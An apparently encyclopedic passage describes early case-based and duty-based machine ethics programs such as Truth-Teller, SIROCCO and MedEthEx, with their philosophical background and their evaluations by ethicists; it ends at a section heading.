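# Implemented machine ethics systems using cases and prima facie duties

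## What these programs were and the ideas behind them

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral considerations into the decisions of programs and robots. Between the mid-1990s and the late 2010s, a few small teams in the United States wrote programs that worked through ethical dilemmas, either by comparing them with earlier cases or by balancing duties that can override one another. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh produced Truth-Teller, and McLaren later wrote SIROCCO. A group at Northwestern University built MoralDM. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, created MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth, and eventually ran rules for balancing duties on a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

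The philosopher James Moor called programs of this sort explicit ethical agents. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) explain the term by comparison with a chess program. A chess program represents the board and computes its next move from that representation, and an explicit ethical agent does the same with ethical principles. By contrast, a cash machine deals honestly with its customers only because its programmers made it count accurately, and it holds no representation of honesty.

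### A patient refuses treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, built MedEthEx to advise on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment and the doctor must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. A doctor should not press a patient who understands what he is refusing and has settled reasons for it. But some patients refuse because they have heard a false rumour about the drug, or because they are in pain or frightened, and then it is less clear that the refusal is fully their own.

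Someone has to describe the case to a program that advises the doctor, because the program cannot work directly from the conversation at the bedside. The description covers how much harm the refusal will probably cause, how much good the treatment would do and how far the decision is the patient's own. Properties like these, which bear on whether an action is right, are the features of the case, and the programs usually store them as small whole numbers. The program also needs a way to reach an answer when the features favor different actions. To judge whether its answers are any good, its builders need some answers they already trust.

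Before they turned to duties, the Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen tried the simplest way to get from features to an answer, which is to add up happiness. Their program Jeremy implemented hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. For each action, the user estimated how pleasant the result would be for each person and how likely it was. Jeremy scored pleasantness from 2 to −2 and likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied the two scores for each person, and added up the products for each action.

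Suppose a user enters the refusing patient and his daughter. If the doctor accepts the refusal, the patient is somewhat likely to suffer badly (−2 × 0.5 = −1.0) and the daughter is very likely to be somewhat distressed (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), for a total of −1.8. If the doctor tries again, the patient is very likely to be somewhat annoyed (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8) and the daughter has a fair chance of some relief (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), for a total of −0.3. Jeremy therefore picks trying again. With these estimates, it would make the same choice whether the patient refused because of a lifelong religious conviction or because of a misprint in a leaflet, since the calculation doesn't account for whose decision it is. Anderson and colleagues make the same objection when they point out that this kind of arithmetic can permit killing one person to save five.

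### Casuistry

Casuistry settles a moral question by comparing it with cases whose answers people already agree on. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Their confidence in it came largely from taking part in the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, whose eleven members differed in profession and outlook. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes Toulmin's recollection that the commissioners usually agreed on even quite detailed recommendations but justified them with different principles, the Catholics with Catholic ones and the humanists with humanist ones. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that moral knowledge lies first in recognizing clear examples of fairness, cruelty or lying, and that general principles come later.

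*Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, a paper on assessing health technologies, sets out the steps of the procedure in order. The casuist first describes the circumstances (who, what, when, where, how and by what means) and picks out the maxims that bear on them. Maxims are short rule-like sayings; *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* gives "tell the truth" and "be compassionate" as examples. The casuist then looks for paradigm cases, which have a generally accepted solution, and decides what to do in the new case by considering how it resembles and differs from them.

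Benjamin also reports a dispute that shows where the method can stall. A hospital ethics committee was drawing up a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids them. The committee treated it as settled that an adult Witness may refuse even a lifesaving transfusion. The new case was a pregnant Witness. Some members held that she had the same right over her own body as any other Witness, while some of the physicians saw the fetus as a second patient and were unwilling to do nothing. After two years and numerous changes of position, the committee gave up on a rule and only described the competing principles. Everyone could see how the two cases were alike and how they differed, but they could not agree on how much the difference mattered. A program that compares cases also needs a source for that information.

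James Gaffney (1990) raised a second difficulty, about the paradigm cases themselves, in his review of *The Abuse of Casuistry*. He objected that Jonsen and Toulmin treat the commission's consensus as correct without giving any reason to think so or saying what "correct" would mean. He added that some moral questions, such as how to organize and pay for health care, do not break up into sets of similar cases. The first objection is more serious for a program that turns precedents into verdicts, because the program passes on any mistakes in them. A person who only wants precedents to think with can use a mistaken one, provided the reasoning behind it can be inspected.

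### Ross's duties and the missing procedure

The duty-based programs build on the ideas of the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. He thinks he should break it, but that the promise still has weight of its own, and that a theory that denies this misdescribes how people think. He calls such an obligation a prima facie duty, meaning one that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the situation. He apologizes for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests an appearance that may turn out to be false, and he means a real element of the situation.

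Ross named seven such duties:

- fidelity: keep promises, including the implicit promise not to lie
- reparation: make up for wrongs one has done
- gratitude: return services that others have done
- justice: see that happiness goes to people in proportion to merit
- beneficence: make other people's condition better
- self-improvement: improve one's own virtue or intelligence
- nonmaleficence: do not injure others

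Ross offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five of the duties as basic, because Ross went on to treat justice and self-improvement as part of beneficence. Ross held that nonmaleficence is more binding than beneficence, so one may not steal from one person to give alms to another. He also held that a promise outweighs a slightly larger good elsewhere. If keeping it would bring its recipient 1,000 units of good, the chance to bring 1,001 units to someone else does not justify breaking it. A much larger difference would justify breaking it, but Ross gave no figure.

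Ross also gave no general procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. The agent studies the situation until he forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing than the others. Ross compared this to judging a poem, whose beauty nobody deduces from the merits and defects of its parts. He closed his account with a line from Aristotle, which the lecture slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* translate as "The decision rests with perception."

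Critics have long found this unsatisfying. John Rawls called a view of this type "half a conception" because it gives two people who weigh the principles differently no way to continue the discussion. Anderson and colleagues require a theory of right action to be consistent, cover every dilemma, be possible to follow and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they argue that Ross's theory can fail on all four counts. An act can be right according to one duty and wrong according to another, and anyone who wants to do something can declare the duty in its favour to be the weightiest.

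Ross can answer the charge of inconsistency. An act can be prima facie right because it relieves distress and prima facie wrong because it breaks a promise, without contradiction, since neither is a verdict on the whole act. The worry about rationalization is more serious, and he could reply only that no honest theory does better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought loyalty to the facts mattered more than a neat system. He could also point out that Rawls achieved his own system by ranking one principle strictly above another, so that no gain to the worst-off, however large, could justify a trivial violation of rights.

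Ross deliberately left out a general rule for resolving conflicts between duties, so writing one contradicts him, although the Andersons describe themselves as completing his theory. He might have accepted a narrower rule, for one type of dilemma with two possible actions and three relevant duties, as a summary of considered opinions. MedEthEx was an attempt at such a rule. It used duties from principlism, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's approach to medical ethics, instead of Ross's full list.

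To find such a rule, the Andersons and Armen turned to Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which involves going back and forth between judgments about particular cases and general principles, revising either until they fit together. Daniels (2003), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, notes the standing criticism that the method leaves the justification of the moral intuitions themselves in doubt. The version in MedEthEx is more exposed to that criticism than Rawls's own because, as Anderson and colleagues describe it, the program keeps the ethicists' verdicts fixed and refines only its rule until it matches them.

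### Case-based reasoning and learning rules from examples

In case-based reasoning, a program handles a new problem by comparing it with stored ones. A garage program, for example, might have two cars on file. Car A would not start, its headlights were dim and its tank was half full, and the fault was a flat battery. Car B would not start, its headlights were bright and its fuel gauge stood at zero, and the fault was an empty tank. A new car will not start and has dim headlights. It matches A on two points and B on one, so the program retrieves A and suggests a flat battery. If the new car's gauge also stands at zero, it matches each stored car on two points. Choosing between them then requires a judgment about which features matter more, the same problem that held up the hospital committee. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO use case-based reasoning, which naturally appealed to people who admired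 casuistry.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) produces a rule instead of a precedent. The programmer supplies background facts, positive examples for which some relation holds, and negative examples for which it does not. The program searches for if-then rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. Suppose it must learn the relation "grandparent" and the facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's parent. The positive example is Ann and Cara, and the negative examples are Ann and Bob, Bob and Cara, and Cara and Ann.

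1. The program starts with the rule that anyone is a grandparent of anyone. This covers the positive example and also all three negative ones.
2. It adds the condition that X must be a parent of somebody. Cara has no children, so Cara and Ann drop out. Two negative examples remain.
3. It adds that this somebody must be a parent of Y. Ann and Bob drop out, since Bob is not his own parent, and Bob and Cara drop out for the same reason. Ann and Cara stay.

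The finished rule also works for families outside the examples, though passing the test on the examples does not guarantee this. The rule "X is Ann and Y is Cara" would pass too but be useless for other families, so whether a rule generalizes depends heavily on how the search chooses among the rules that pass. In the duty-based programs, the relation to learn is "this action is ethically preferable to that one".

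In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren (2011) argues that first-order logic is not applicable to ethical principles because they are too abstract for formal deduction. MedEthEx, whose ILP rules are written in a part of first-order logic, is only a weak counterexample, because a person deals with most of the abstraction that worried McLaren before the program applies its rules. That person judges how severe the harm is and whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and enters the judgment as a number.

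### Three different aims

All six programs take in a dilemma and return an output, but their builders had different goals, so the programs shouldn't all be credited with the same ability to reason about ethics. Zhong and colleagues include both advising people and mimicking their decisions among the field's goals. They also distinguish normative ethics, the study of how one ought to act, from descriptive ethics, the study of how people actually judge.

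Truth-Teller and SIROCCO were meant to support human ethical reasoning, which McLaren distinguishes from replacing it. They return a comparison or a set of relevant material, and the reader makes the judgment. Such a program does well if a knowledgeable reader finds its comparisons apt and its precedents relevant, and it fails if it omits the precedent an expert would have thought of first.

MoralDM was meant to predict what people will choose. If most people judge a case badly, an accurate program of this kind has to reproduce their judgment, so its accuracy is no evidence that its answers are right.

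MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth were meant to identify the right action. Their answers can be checked only against the judgments of ethicists, and Anderson and colleagues accept that the system can learn a principle only as far as the experts agree. They chose medical ethics partly because they found more agreement there than in other areas of applied ethics. In practice the test resembles MoralDM's, since both check for a match with human judgments, but they differ in whose judgments count and in what a match is supposed to prove. Gaffney's question about the commission applies again. The builders can at most repeat what Ross said of his own method, that the convictions of thoughtful people are the only data ethics has.

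If most of the public would press the refusing patient to reconsider but medical ethicists would accept his decision, a predictive program should answer "try again" and a program of the MedEthEx type should answer "accept". A program that supports reflection need not give either answer, as long as it retrieves the earlier cases worth reading. The Andersons and Armen presented MedEthEx as an advisor whose human user makes the final decision, but its advice is still a claim about which action is right.

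The table lists the programs by date of first main publication.

| System | Date | Authors | Domain | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | 1995 | Bruce McLaren, Kevin Ashley | Whether to tell the truth | Two dilemmas in structured form | A comparison of the two |
| SIROCCO | 1999 (dissertation), 2003 (journal article) | Bruce McLaren | Engineering ethics | An engineer's dilemma in structured form | Past cases and code provisions that may bear on it |
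| MedEthEx | 2005–2006 | Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson, Chris Armen | Patients who refuse treatment | Levels of three duties for each of two actions | The preferable action |
| MoralDM | 2008 | Morteza Dehghani, Emmett Tomai, Kenneth Forbus, Matthew Klenk | Moral choices from psychology experiments | A written dilemma | The choice people are likely to make |
| EthEl | 2008 | Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson | Reminding patients to take medication | Facts about the medication and the patient's response | Whether to remind the patient, notify a doctor or do neither |
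| GenEth | 2014 | Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson | Any domain an ethicist can describe in cases | An ethicist's judged cases, entered in a dialogue | Duties and a decision principle |

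## How Truth-Teller compared two dilemmas about telling the truth

Truth-Teller compared two dilemmas about whether someone should tell the truth and wrote a short text describing their similarities and differences. It did not recommend an action in either dilemma. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, wanted the text to include reasons for or against telling the truth that applied in both cases, more strongly in one, or in only one.

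The approach came partly from law. Ashley had worked with Edwina Rissland on HYPO, a program that reasoned about trade secrets by comparing and contrasting legal cases. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) presented this as a way to argue in fields without strong causal theories or well-understood regularities. McLaren and Ashley placed practical ethics among these fields, because people have to justify their ethical decisions but cannot prove them correct. A legal precedent comes with a court's ruling, so a lawyer who shows that a new case resembles it has an argument for the same result, but Truth-Teller's cases included only the reasons on each side, with no ruling for the program to carry over to a similar case.

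The other influence was the medical ethicist Carson Strong's version of casuistry, in which one looks for a paradigm case to justify each option and then decides which of those cases is closest to the new problem. Truth-Teller did not carry out Strong's procedure, but it made the kind of comparison that the last step needs.

### What a case contained

A person first turned each story into a network of actors, relationships, possible actions and reasons. The actors were the truth teller, who has to decide whether to tell the truth; the truth receiver, who would hear it; and anyone else the decision would affect. The program had a catalog of about 80 relationships, such as family, commercial and acquaintance ones, grouped under broader types such as high trust, minimal trust and authority.

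Each case included telling the truth as one possible action and not telling it, by lying or keeping silent, as another. Some cases also had an alternative action. In one, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother. The alternative is to talk to his father first.

Each action had reasons attached, and the program arranged all its reasons in a hierarchy adapted from Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. The top level was fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm, and every more specific reason came under one of these. Each reason had three other properties: how critical the consequences were, whether it was altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supported it.

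The main published example compares a lawyer with a baseball coach. Victor is a young lawyer with his own business, and a client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled. Should he tell the client? Terry coaches a Little League team and discovers halfway through the season that Sammie, the star player, is three months over age. Should he ignore it? The encoded cases contained these reasons:

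| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Truth receiver | His client | The league authority |
| Reasons to tell the truth | Goodwill that may benefit Victor later; avoiding an unknown future harm to the client; the client's right to consumer information; the client's right to know about professional inexperience | Showing honesty to the children; fairness to the other teams under the rules of the game |
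| Reasons to keep silent | Financial gain for Victor; Victor's professional status | A competitive advantage for Terry, Sammie and the team; sparing Sammie emotional distress |

Neither story mentions goodwill, professional status or Sammie's feelings. Whoever encoded the cases had to think of these considerations, and so did much of the ethical reasoning before the program ran.

### From two cases to a text

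The program worked in four phases, which McLaren and Ashley call alignment, qualification, marshaling and interpretation.

During alignment, Truth-Teller matched the parts of one case with the parts of the other. Victor's two reasons about the client's right to information and Terry's reason about the rules of the game each appear in only one case, but all three come under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program linked them as an abstract match. It linked Victor's money and status with Terry's competitive advantage in the same way, because both come under producing benefit. Terry's wish to show honesty to children had no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marked it as a distinction.

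During qualification, the program tagged each reason with information about its strength. It tagged the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience as altruistic, backed by a principle and of average criticality. It also tagged this reason as high in trust and duty, because clients depend on their lawyers. It gave Terry's fairness reason the same tags, except that trust and duty were average, because a coach has no special relationship with the players on other teams.

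The program then compared the matched reasons. One reason is stronger than another if it is more critical, or if it is higher in at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower in none. Victor's fairness reason is higher in trust and duty and equal in the rest, so it is stronger. Because the rule uses no weights, if Victor's reason had been selfish but still high in trust and duty, neither reason would have counted as stronger, and the program would have left unresolved the sort of conflict that Ross left to judgment. As published, the rule can also contradict itself. If one reason is more critical, the other is higher in trust, and they are equal in everything else, each counts as stronger than the other. Presumably the program was meant to check criticality first.

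Marshaling meant choosing what to put in the text. The program assigned each pair of cases to one of five types:

- comparable dilemmas with similar reasons both for telling the truth and for not telling it
- comparable dilemmas with similarly critical consequences
- dilemmas with similar reasons on one side only
- incomparable dilemmas with no similar reasons for the same action
- incomparable dilemmas whose consequences differ in how critical they are

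Victor's and Terry's cases belong to the first type. For this type, the program presented the similarities first and then argued for each person in turn that he had the stronger case for telling the truth. The fairness match appeared in both parts, first as a similarity and then as something that weighed more in one case.

In the last phase the program turned its selections into sentences by following a path through a network of sentence types, with a separate part of the network for each type of comparison. The finished text reports that Victor and Terry face similar dilemmas, with fairness as a shared reason to tell the truth and benefit as a shared reason not to. It then makes one point for Victor, that the fairness reason is stronger in his case because of the trust and duty between him and his client. It makes four points for Terry:

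1. He can set an example of honesty for children.
2. The benefit he would get from silence is probably small.
3. Principles support all of his reasons for telling the truth, whereas Victor's hope of goodwill has no principle behind it.
4. His reasons for telling the truth are all altruistic, whereas Victor's hope of goodwill is selfish.

The last two points both depend on Victor's hope of goodwill. If the person encoding the case had left out this hope, both points would have disappeared and Victor would have compared better with Terry, despite having one fewer reason to tell the truth. An extra selfish motive may make an honest act less admirable, but it doesn't seem to weaken the case for being honest.

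The text also leaves out two of the encoded reasons, the unknown harm to Victor's client and the distress to Sammie. Both would have supported Victor's side of the comparison, since the first is a reason for him to speak and the second a reason for Terry not to. The output therefore makes the argument seem more one-sided than the encoded cases do.

McLaren and Ashley also compared Victor with Josh, to show that the program adapted its text to the dilemmas it was comparing. Josh recognizes a man from the newspaper who has murdered two of his three ex-wives. The third, Judy, is Josh's neighbor, and the man asks him where she lives. This time the program began with the difference between the dilemmas, reporting that Josh's decision was a matter of life and death and that the two were therefore hard to compare. It gave Josh's reasons for not telling the truth and listed Victor's as far less critical,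 but did not argue about who had the better case for honesty. It still did not conclude that Josh should withhold the address.

### The ethicists' grades

Five professional ethicists graded the program's texts in what McLaren and Ashley call a formative evaluation, a test during development to find out what needs work. In the first experiment, they read 20 texts that Truth-Teller had written about randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with one text by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which or how many. They were asked to grade the texts like short answers by college undergraduates and to ignore clumsy wording unless it affected the substance. They gave each text three grades from 1 to 10, for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context.

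In the second experiment, the same ethicists read five more of the program's texts, each comparing Victor with someone else, and graded the five as a set. These included the comparisons with Terry and Josh.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

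One of the human texts had the highest mean on every scale, with 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 on each of the other two scales. The other human text must then have averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts scored higher than it on all three scales. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging. But this compares the best two of 20 program texts with the weaker of two human texts, and the people and the program wrote about different pairs of cases. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that they had too few human texts and no shared pairs, and explain that a stricter design would have been premature at that stage. They conclude that the program's comparisons were mostly reasonable but not as good as people's.

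They attribute the higher grades in the second experiment at least partly to its design, because the program's sensitivity to context is easier to see when the same case is paired with five others. That is plausible, since context sensitivity went from the lowest of the three scores to the highest. However, the two experiments also used different pairs, and each ethicist gave only one grade per scale for the whole set, so the gain of less than one point could have other causes.

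Some of the judges had links to the project. The five people McLaren and Ashley thank for taking part include Strong, whose model of casuistry they hoped to build towards, and Matthew Keefer, who published with Ashley a year later. The judges weren't told who wrote each text, which should have limited any favoritism, but they could probably recognize the program's stiff, repetitive phrasing.

### What a good comparison shows

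The grades are reasonable evidence that ethicists found the texts relevant and fairly sensible. They are weaker evidence about the program's own contribution, because a person had already supplied the reasons, the beneficiaries and the relationships. The experiments lacked a useful control, such as a much simpler program that printed the two lists of reasons side by side. Most of the credit would belong to the encoding if ethicists had graded those lists at 5 or 6, and to the matching and selecting if they had graded them at 2 or 3. The experiments also did not test whether people made better decisions after reading the comparisons, which matters most for a program meant to support human reasoning.

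In their written comments, several ethicists objected that the program did not consider "what if" questions. It took the facts of each case as fixed, so it could not consider, for example, whether Victor's duty to speak would lapse if an experienced colleague were supervising him. McLaren and Ashley replied that handling such questions would require a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors, and they considered borrowing a method of modifying cases from Ashley's legal work.

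The ethicists also tended to question the abstract matches. One doubted that "producing benefit" was a meaningful link between enhancing one's professional status and making money. McLaren and Ashley suggested that the hierarchy might need a more specific category, such as selfish job benefits. They also suggested that people may usually look for exact matches between reasons or principles when thinking about dilemmas. That would be a more serious problem for Truth-Teller, because every similarity it reported between Victor's reasons and Terry's was an abstract match. McLaren and Ashley had not yet worked out when an abstract match was worth reporting.

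A later study of how people reason about disclosure makes the "what if" objection look more important. In *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, Ashley and Keefer (1996) gave twelve dilemmas to fourteen high school students and six graduate students in medical ethics. In one, Dr. Lewis has an elderly patient with hypertension who needs a longer rest from her demanding family than the three hospital days Medicare will pay for, and he must decide whether to report that her condition is more serious than it is. One graduate student said he should not, because that would cheat everyone who pays for the system. Another started from the doctor's obligation to provide adequate care and looked for honest ways to meet it, including a free-care fund, a nursing home away from the family and a different but correct diagnosis with longer coverage. This student thought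 Dr. Lewis should make the false report only if all of these failed and a longer stay was in the patient's medical interest.

The second student changed the dilemma before answering it, but Truth-Teller could consider a free-care fund only if someone had already entered it as an alternative action. Ashley and Keefer concluded that reasoning from the obligations of a role, as this student did, is "not strictly speaking" case-based, though they thought teaching with cases was uniquely suited to developing the skills such reasoning requires. If they are right, a program that compares cases well may be more useful as a teaching aid than as a model of how experienced people reason about ethics.

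Truth-Teller also could not find a relevant case to compare with a new one, so it had to be given both. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, suggested pairing it with SIROCCO, which searched a database for similar past cases, but noted that the two programs represented cases differently.

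## How SIROCCO found past cases and code provisions for engineers' dilemmas

SIROCCO took a description of an engineer's dilemma and returned provisions of a professional code and past cases that might be relevant to it. The name stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes, and *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) lists engineers and students as its intended users.

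The cases came from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which set up its Board of Ethical Review in June 1954 because engineers and local branches kept asking how its code of ethics applied in specific circumstances. According to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published* (2021), the first published case appeared in 1958 and concerned questionable conduct on a hydroelectric project financed by the World Bank. The Board now has seven members, all licensed engineers, and NSPE counts more than 650 opinions. In a typical opinion, the Board states the facts, asks one or more questions about them, cites provisions of the code, discusses earlier cases and reaches a conclusion.

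NSPE's *Public Welfare -- Hazardous Waste* (1992) is an example. Technician A works for an environmental engineering firm, and his supervisor, Engineer B, sends him to sample drums on a client's property. From experience, the technician thinks an analysis would probably show hazardous waste, in which case the law would require special disposal and notice to the authorities. Engineer B tells him only to document the samples. The client gives the firm other business, so Engineer B tells the client that the drums contain "questionable material" and suggests removing them, but does not mention the suspected hazardous waste. The client has another firm take the drums away.

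The Board found Engineer B's conduct unethical. It held that he should have told the client the material might be hazardous and should have recommended an analysis.

### How experts give a vague principle its meaning

The engineers' code makes public safety paramount, but it does not specify whether a drum endangers the public when nobody has analyzed its contents, or how strong a technician's suspicion must be before his supervisor has to act on it. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argued that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such principles intensionally, by stating conditions from which one could deduce whether a principle applies. An extensional definition lists instances instead. For example, the prime numbers below ten can be defined intensionally by their divisors or extensionally as 2, 3, 5 and 7.

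McLaren and Ashley (2000) studied hundreds of professional ethics opinions and came to think that the explanations in them gradually build up extensional definitions of the principles. Each time the Board explains why a provision applies to certain facts, it adds an instance. McLaren calls this linking of an abstract principle to the facts of a case "operationalization." The list of instances is never complete, so it cannot settle every new case, but McLaren hypothesized that these links, together with the Board's citations of earlier cases, would help a program predict which principles and cases are relevant to a new dilemma.

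The hazardous waste opinion operationalizes its principles in several ways, the simplest of which is linking a provision to particular facts. One provision requires engineers to include all relevant information in their professional reports, and the phrase "questionable material" leaves out what Engineer B had good reason to suspect. Later readers can learn from this link that a report can violate the provision by being vague, even if everything in it is true.

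In an opinion, the Board can also decide which of two conflicting provisions prevails on particular facts. The code protects the public but also forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent, and the Board cited provisions of both kinds. It observed that Engineer B had never promised confidentiality and seemed more concerned with keeping a good customer. The opinion shows that a wish to protect future business is a poor reason for keeping quiet about a possible danger, though it doesn't rank safety above confidentiality in general.

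The Board also gives meaning to a principle by comparing cases. In discussing Engineer B, it draws on Case 89-7, in which an engineer inspected the structure of an occupied apartment building for an owner who wanted to sell it. The owner told him in confidence that the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. The engineer warned the owner that people could be injured and briefly mentioned the conversation in his confidential report, but he did not tell the authorities. The Board had found his failure to tell them unethical. Engineer B had even less justification, since he had no confidentiality agreement. The hazardous waste case has since become a precedent itself, and NSPE recounts it in a later opinion on how to weigh an engineer's responsibilities to the public against those to an employer or client.

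### Writing a case as a sequence of events

SIROCCO could not read the Board's prose, so a person had to rewrite each case in what *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* describes as a limited but expressive language. That person chose types of people, objects and events from fixed lists, wrote the story as a series of short statements, and indicated when each event happened relative to the others. They also marked the event that the ethical question was about.

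Besides the events, a stored case recorded which provisions and earlier cases the Board had cited and which events the Board had tied them to. A new case had only the events and the question, because the program was meant to suggest the rest.

Suppose the hazardous waste case is new and the apartment case is already in the database. Much simplified, the two might look like this, with each column in order of time:

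| Hazardous waste (new) | Apartment building (stored) |
|---|---|
| The client hires Engineer B's firm | The client hires the engineer |
| | The engineer finds the structure sound |
| Engineer B learns of a possible danger from his technician | The engineer learns of dangerous defects from the client |
| Engineer B does not tell the client what he suspects (questioned event) | The engineer does not tell the authorities (questioned event) |

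SIROCCO used the order of events when it judged how similar two cases were, as McLaren and Ashley (2011) explain in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*. The order can matter as much as the events themselves. For example, an engineer who learns of a danger and then submits a report without mentioning it has concealed something, but an engineer who learns of the danger a week after submitting the report has not, although he may now have to correct the report. McLaren and Ashley expected techniques that use time order to become more important in legal AI, where researchers were again taking an interest in representing cases as narratives.

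### Finding and matching earlier cases

SIROCCO searched in two stages because comparing the new case in detail with every stored case would have taken too much computation. In the first stage, it retrieved every stored case that shared at least one kind of event with the new case, scored each by how well its events matched, and kept the highest-scoring cases. The apartment case would score high because both cases include a client hiring an engineer, an engineer learning of a danger, and a failure to pass on information.

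However, two cases can share the same kinds of events but differ in who does what. A case in which a client hides a danger from an engineer also contains a hiring, a danger and a silence, but the engineer is the one who isn't told about the danger. In its second stage, the program therefore looked for a structural match, pairing the events of two cases while keeping the roles and the order of events as consistent as possible. If the apartment engineer corresponds to Engineer B in one pair, he should not correspond to the client in another.

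Two long cases can be paired in very many ways. SIROCCO searched these pairings with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding the shortest path to a goal. For each partial path, A* adds the length so far to an estimate of the length remaining, and it always extends the path with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete path it selects is the shortest.

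Here is a small version with invented penalties. Pairing two hirings adds no penalty. Pairing the two events in which an engineer learns of a danger adds 1, because the source and the danger differ. Pairing the two silences also adds 1. Engineer B's discovery could instead be paired with the finding that the building was sound, since both are results of an inspection, which would add 2. Leaving an event of the new case unpaired adds 3, and no other pairings are allowed.

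1. The search pairs the two hirings at a cost of 0. The two remaining events must cost at least 1 each, so the estimated total is 2. Leaving the hiring without a partner would give an estimated total of 5.
2. It extends the cheaper option. Pairing the two discoveries of danger brings the cost to 1 and keeps the estimated total at 2. Using the finding that the building was sound would raise the estimate to 3, and leaving the discovery without a partner would raise it to 4.
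3. It pairs the two silences, which completes the match at a cost of 2. Every other option has an estimated total of at least 3, so none can turn out cheaper and the search stops.

With three events, a person could check every combination by hand. The method is useful when each case has a dozen or more events and a wrong early pairing may look good for several steps.

After ranking the structural matches, the program used what the Board had recorded in the best-matched cases. If the Board had tied a provision to events that matched events in the new case, the program could suggest that provision. It could suggest earlier cases on similar grounds. It listed the possibly relevant provisions and cases, and could add notes about how they interacted. For Engineer B, the apartment case would support suggesting the provisions on public safety and confidentiality, with a note that public safety may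 override confidentiality.

That would give an engineer a good start on the problem. But he would have to read the apartment case and compare it with his own to see that Engineer B had made no promise of confidentiality, a difference the Board counted against Engineer B.

### Testing the suggestions against the Board's citations

McLaren tested the hypothesis with an ablation experiment, comparing the full version of SIROCCO with one that lacked the operationalization information. He also compared SIROCCO with a full-text retrieval program, which searched the words of the opinions without using his links between principles and facts.

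The evaluation compared the program's suggestions with the Board's own citations. The score was the F-measure, *F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the program's suggestions that the Board also cited, and recall (*R*) is the share of the Board's citations that the program suggested. For example, the hazardous waste opinion lists nine numbered provisions besides the preamble. A program that suggested six provisions, four of them on that list, would have a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 4/9, for a score of about 0.53. The evaluation counted exact matches and, separately, gave credit for closely related provisions and cases. The second count is useful because the code is nested, so a program that suggests section II.1 when the Board cited II.1.a is partly right.

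The full SIROCCO did better than both the reduced version and the full-text program. The comparison with the reduced version is better evidence for McLaren's hypothesis, because those two programs shared the same case language and differed in whether they used the operationalization information, while the full-text program differed in many other ways too. As with Truth-Teller, some of SIROCCO's success may be due to the people who encoded the cases. A somewhat less accurate text search that needed no encoding could still be more practical.

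SIROCCO could outperform these weak competitors and still be a poor advisor, because it could miss much of what the Board cites. The Board's citations are also an imperfect answer key, because the Board cites what it needs for its argument, and a program loses points for suggesting an apt precedent that the Board overlooked or thought unnecessary. The Board's statements of fact are already selective, too. Whoever wrote up the hazardous waste case knew that the firm's other business with the client mattered, but an engineer in that situation might not think to mention it.

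Finding relevant precedents in a growing archive is still mostly manual work, according to *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, a book chapter dated 2027. The chapter presents ProEthica, a system in which a large language model extracts the components of a case under the constraints of a formal vocabulary. Its developers also judged retrieval against the precedents that boards had cited, and ProEthica recovered these at higher rates than a method that compared numerical representations of the text. This result fits McLaren's view that the structure of an ethics case helps retrieval, though it does not separately test his operationalizations.

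### Why the program left the verdict to people

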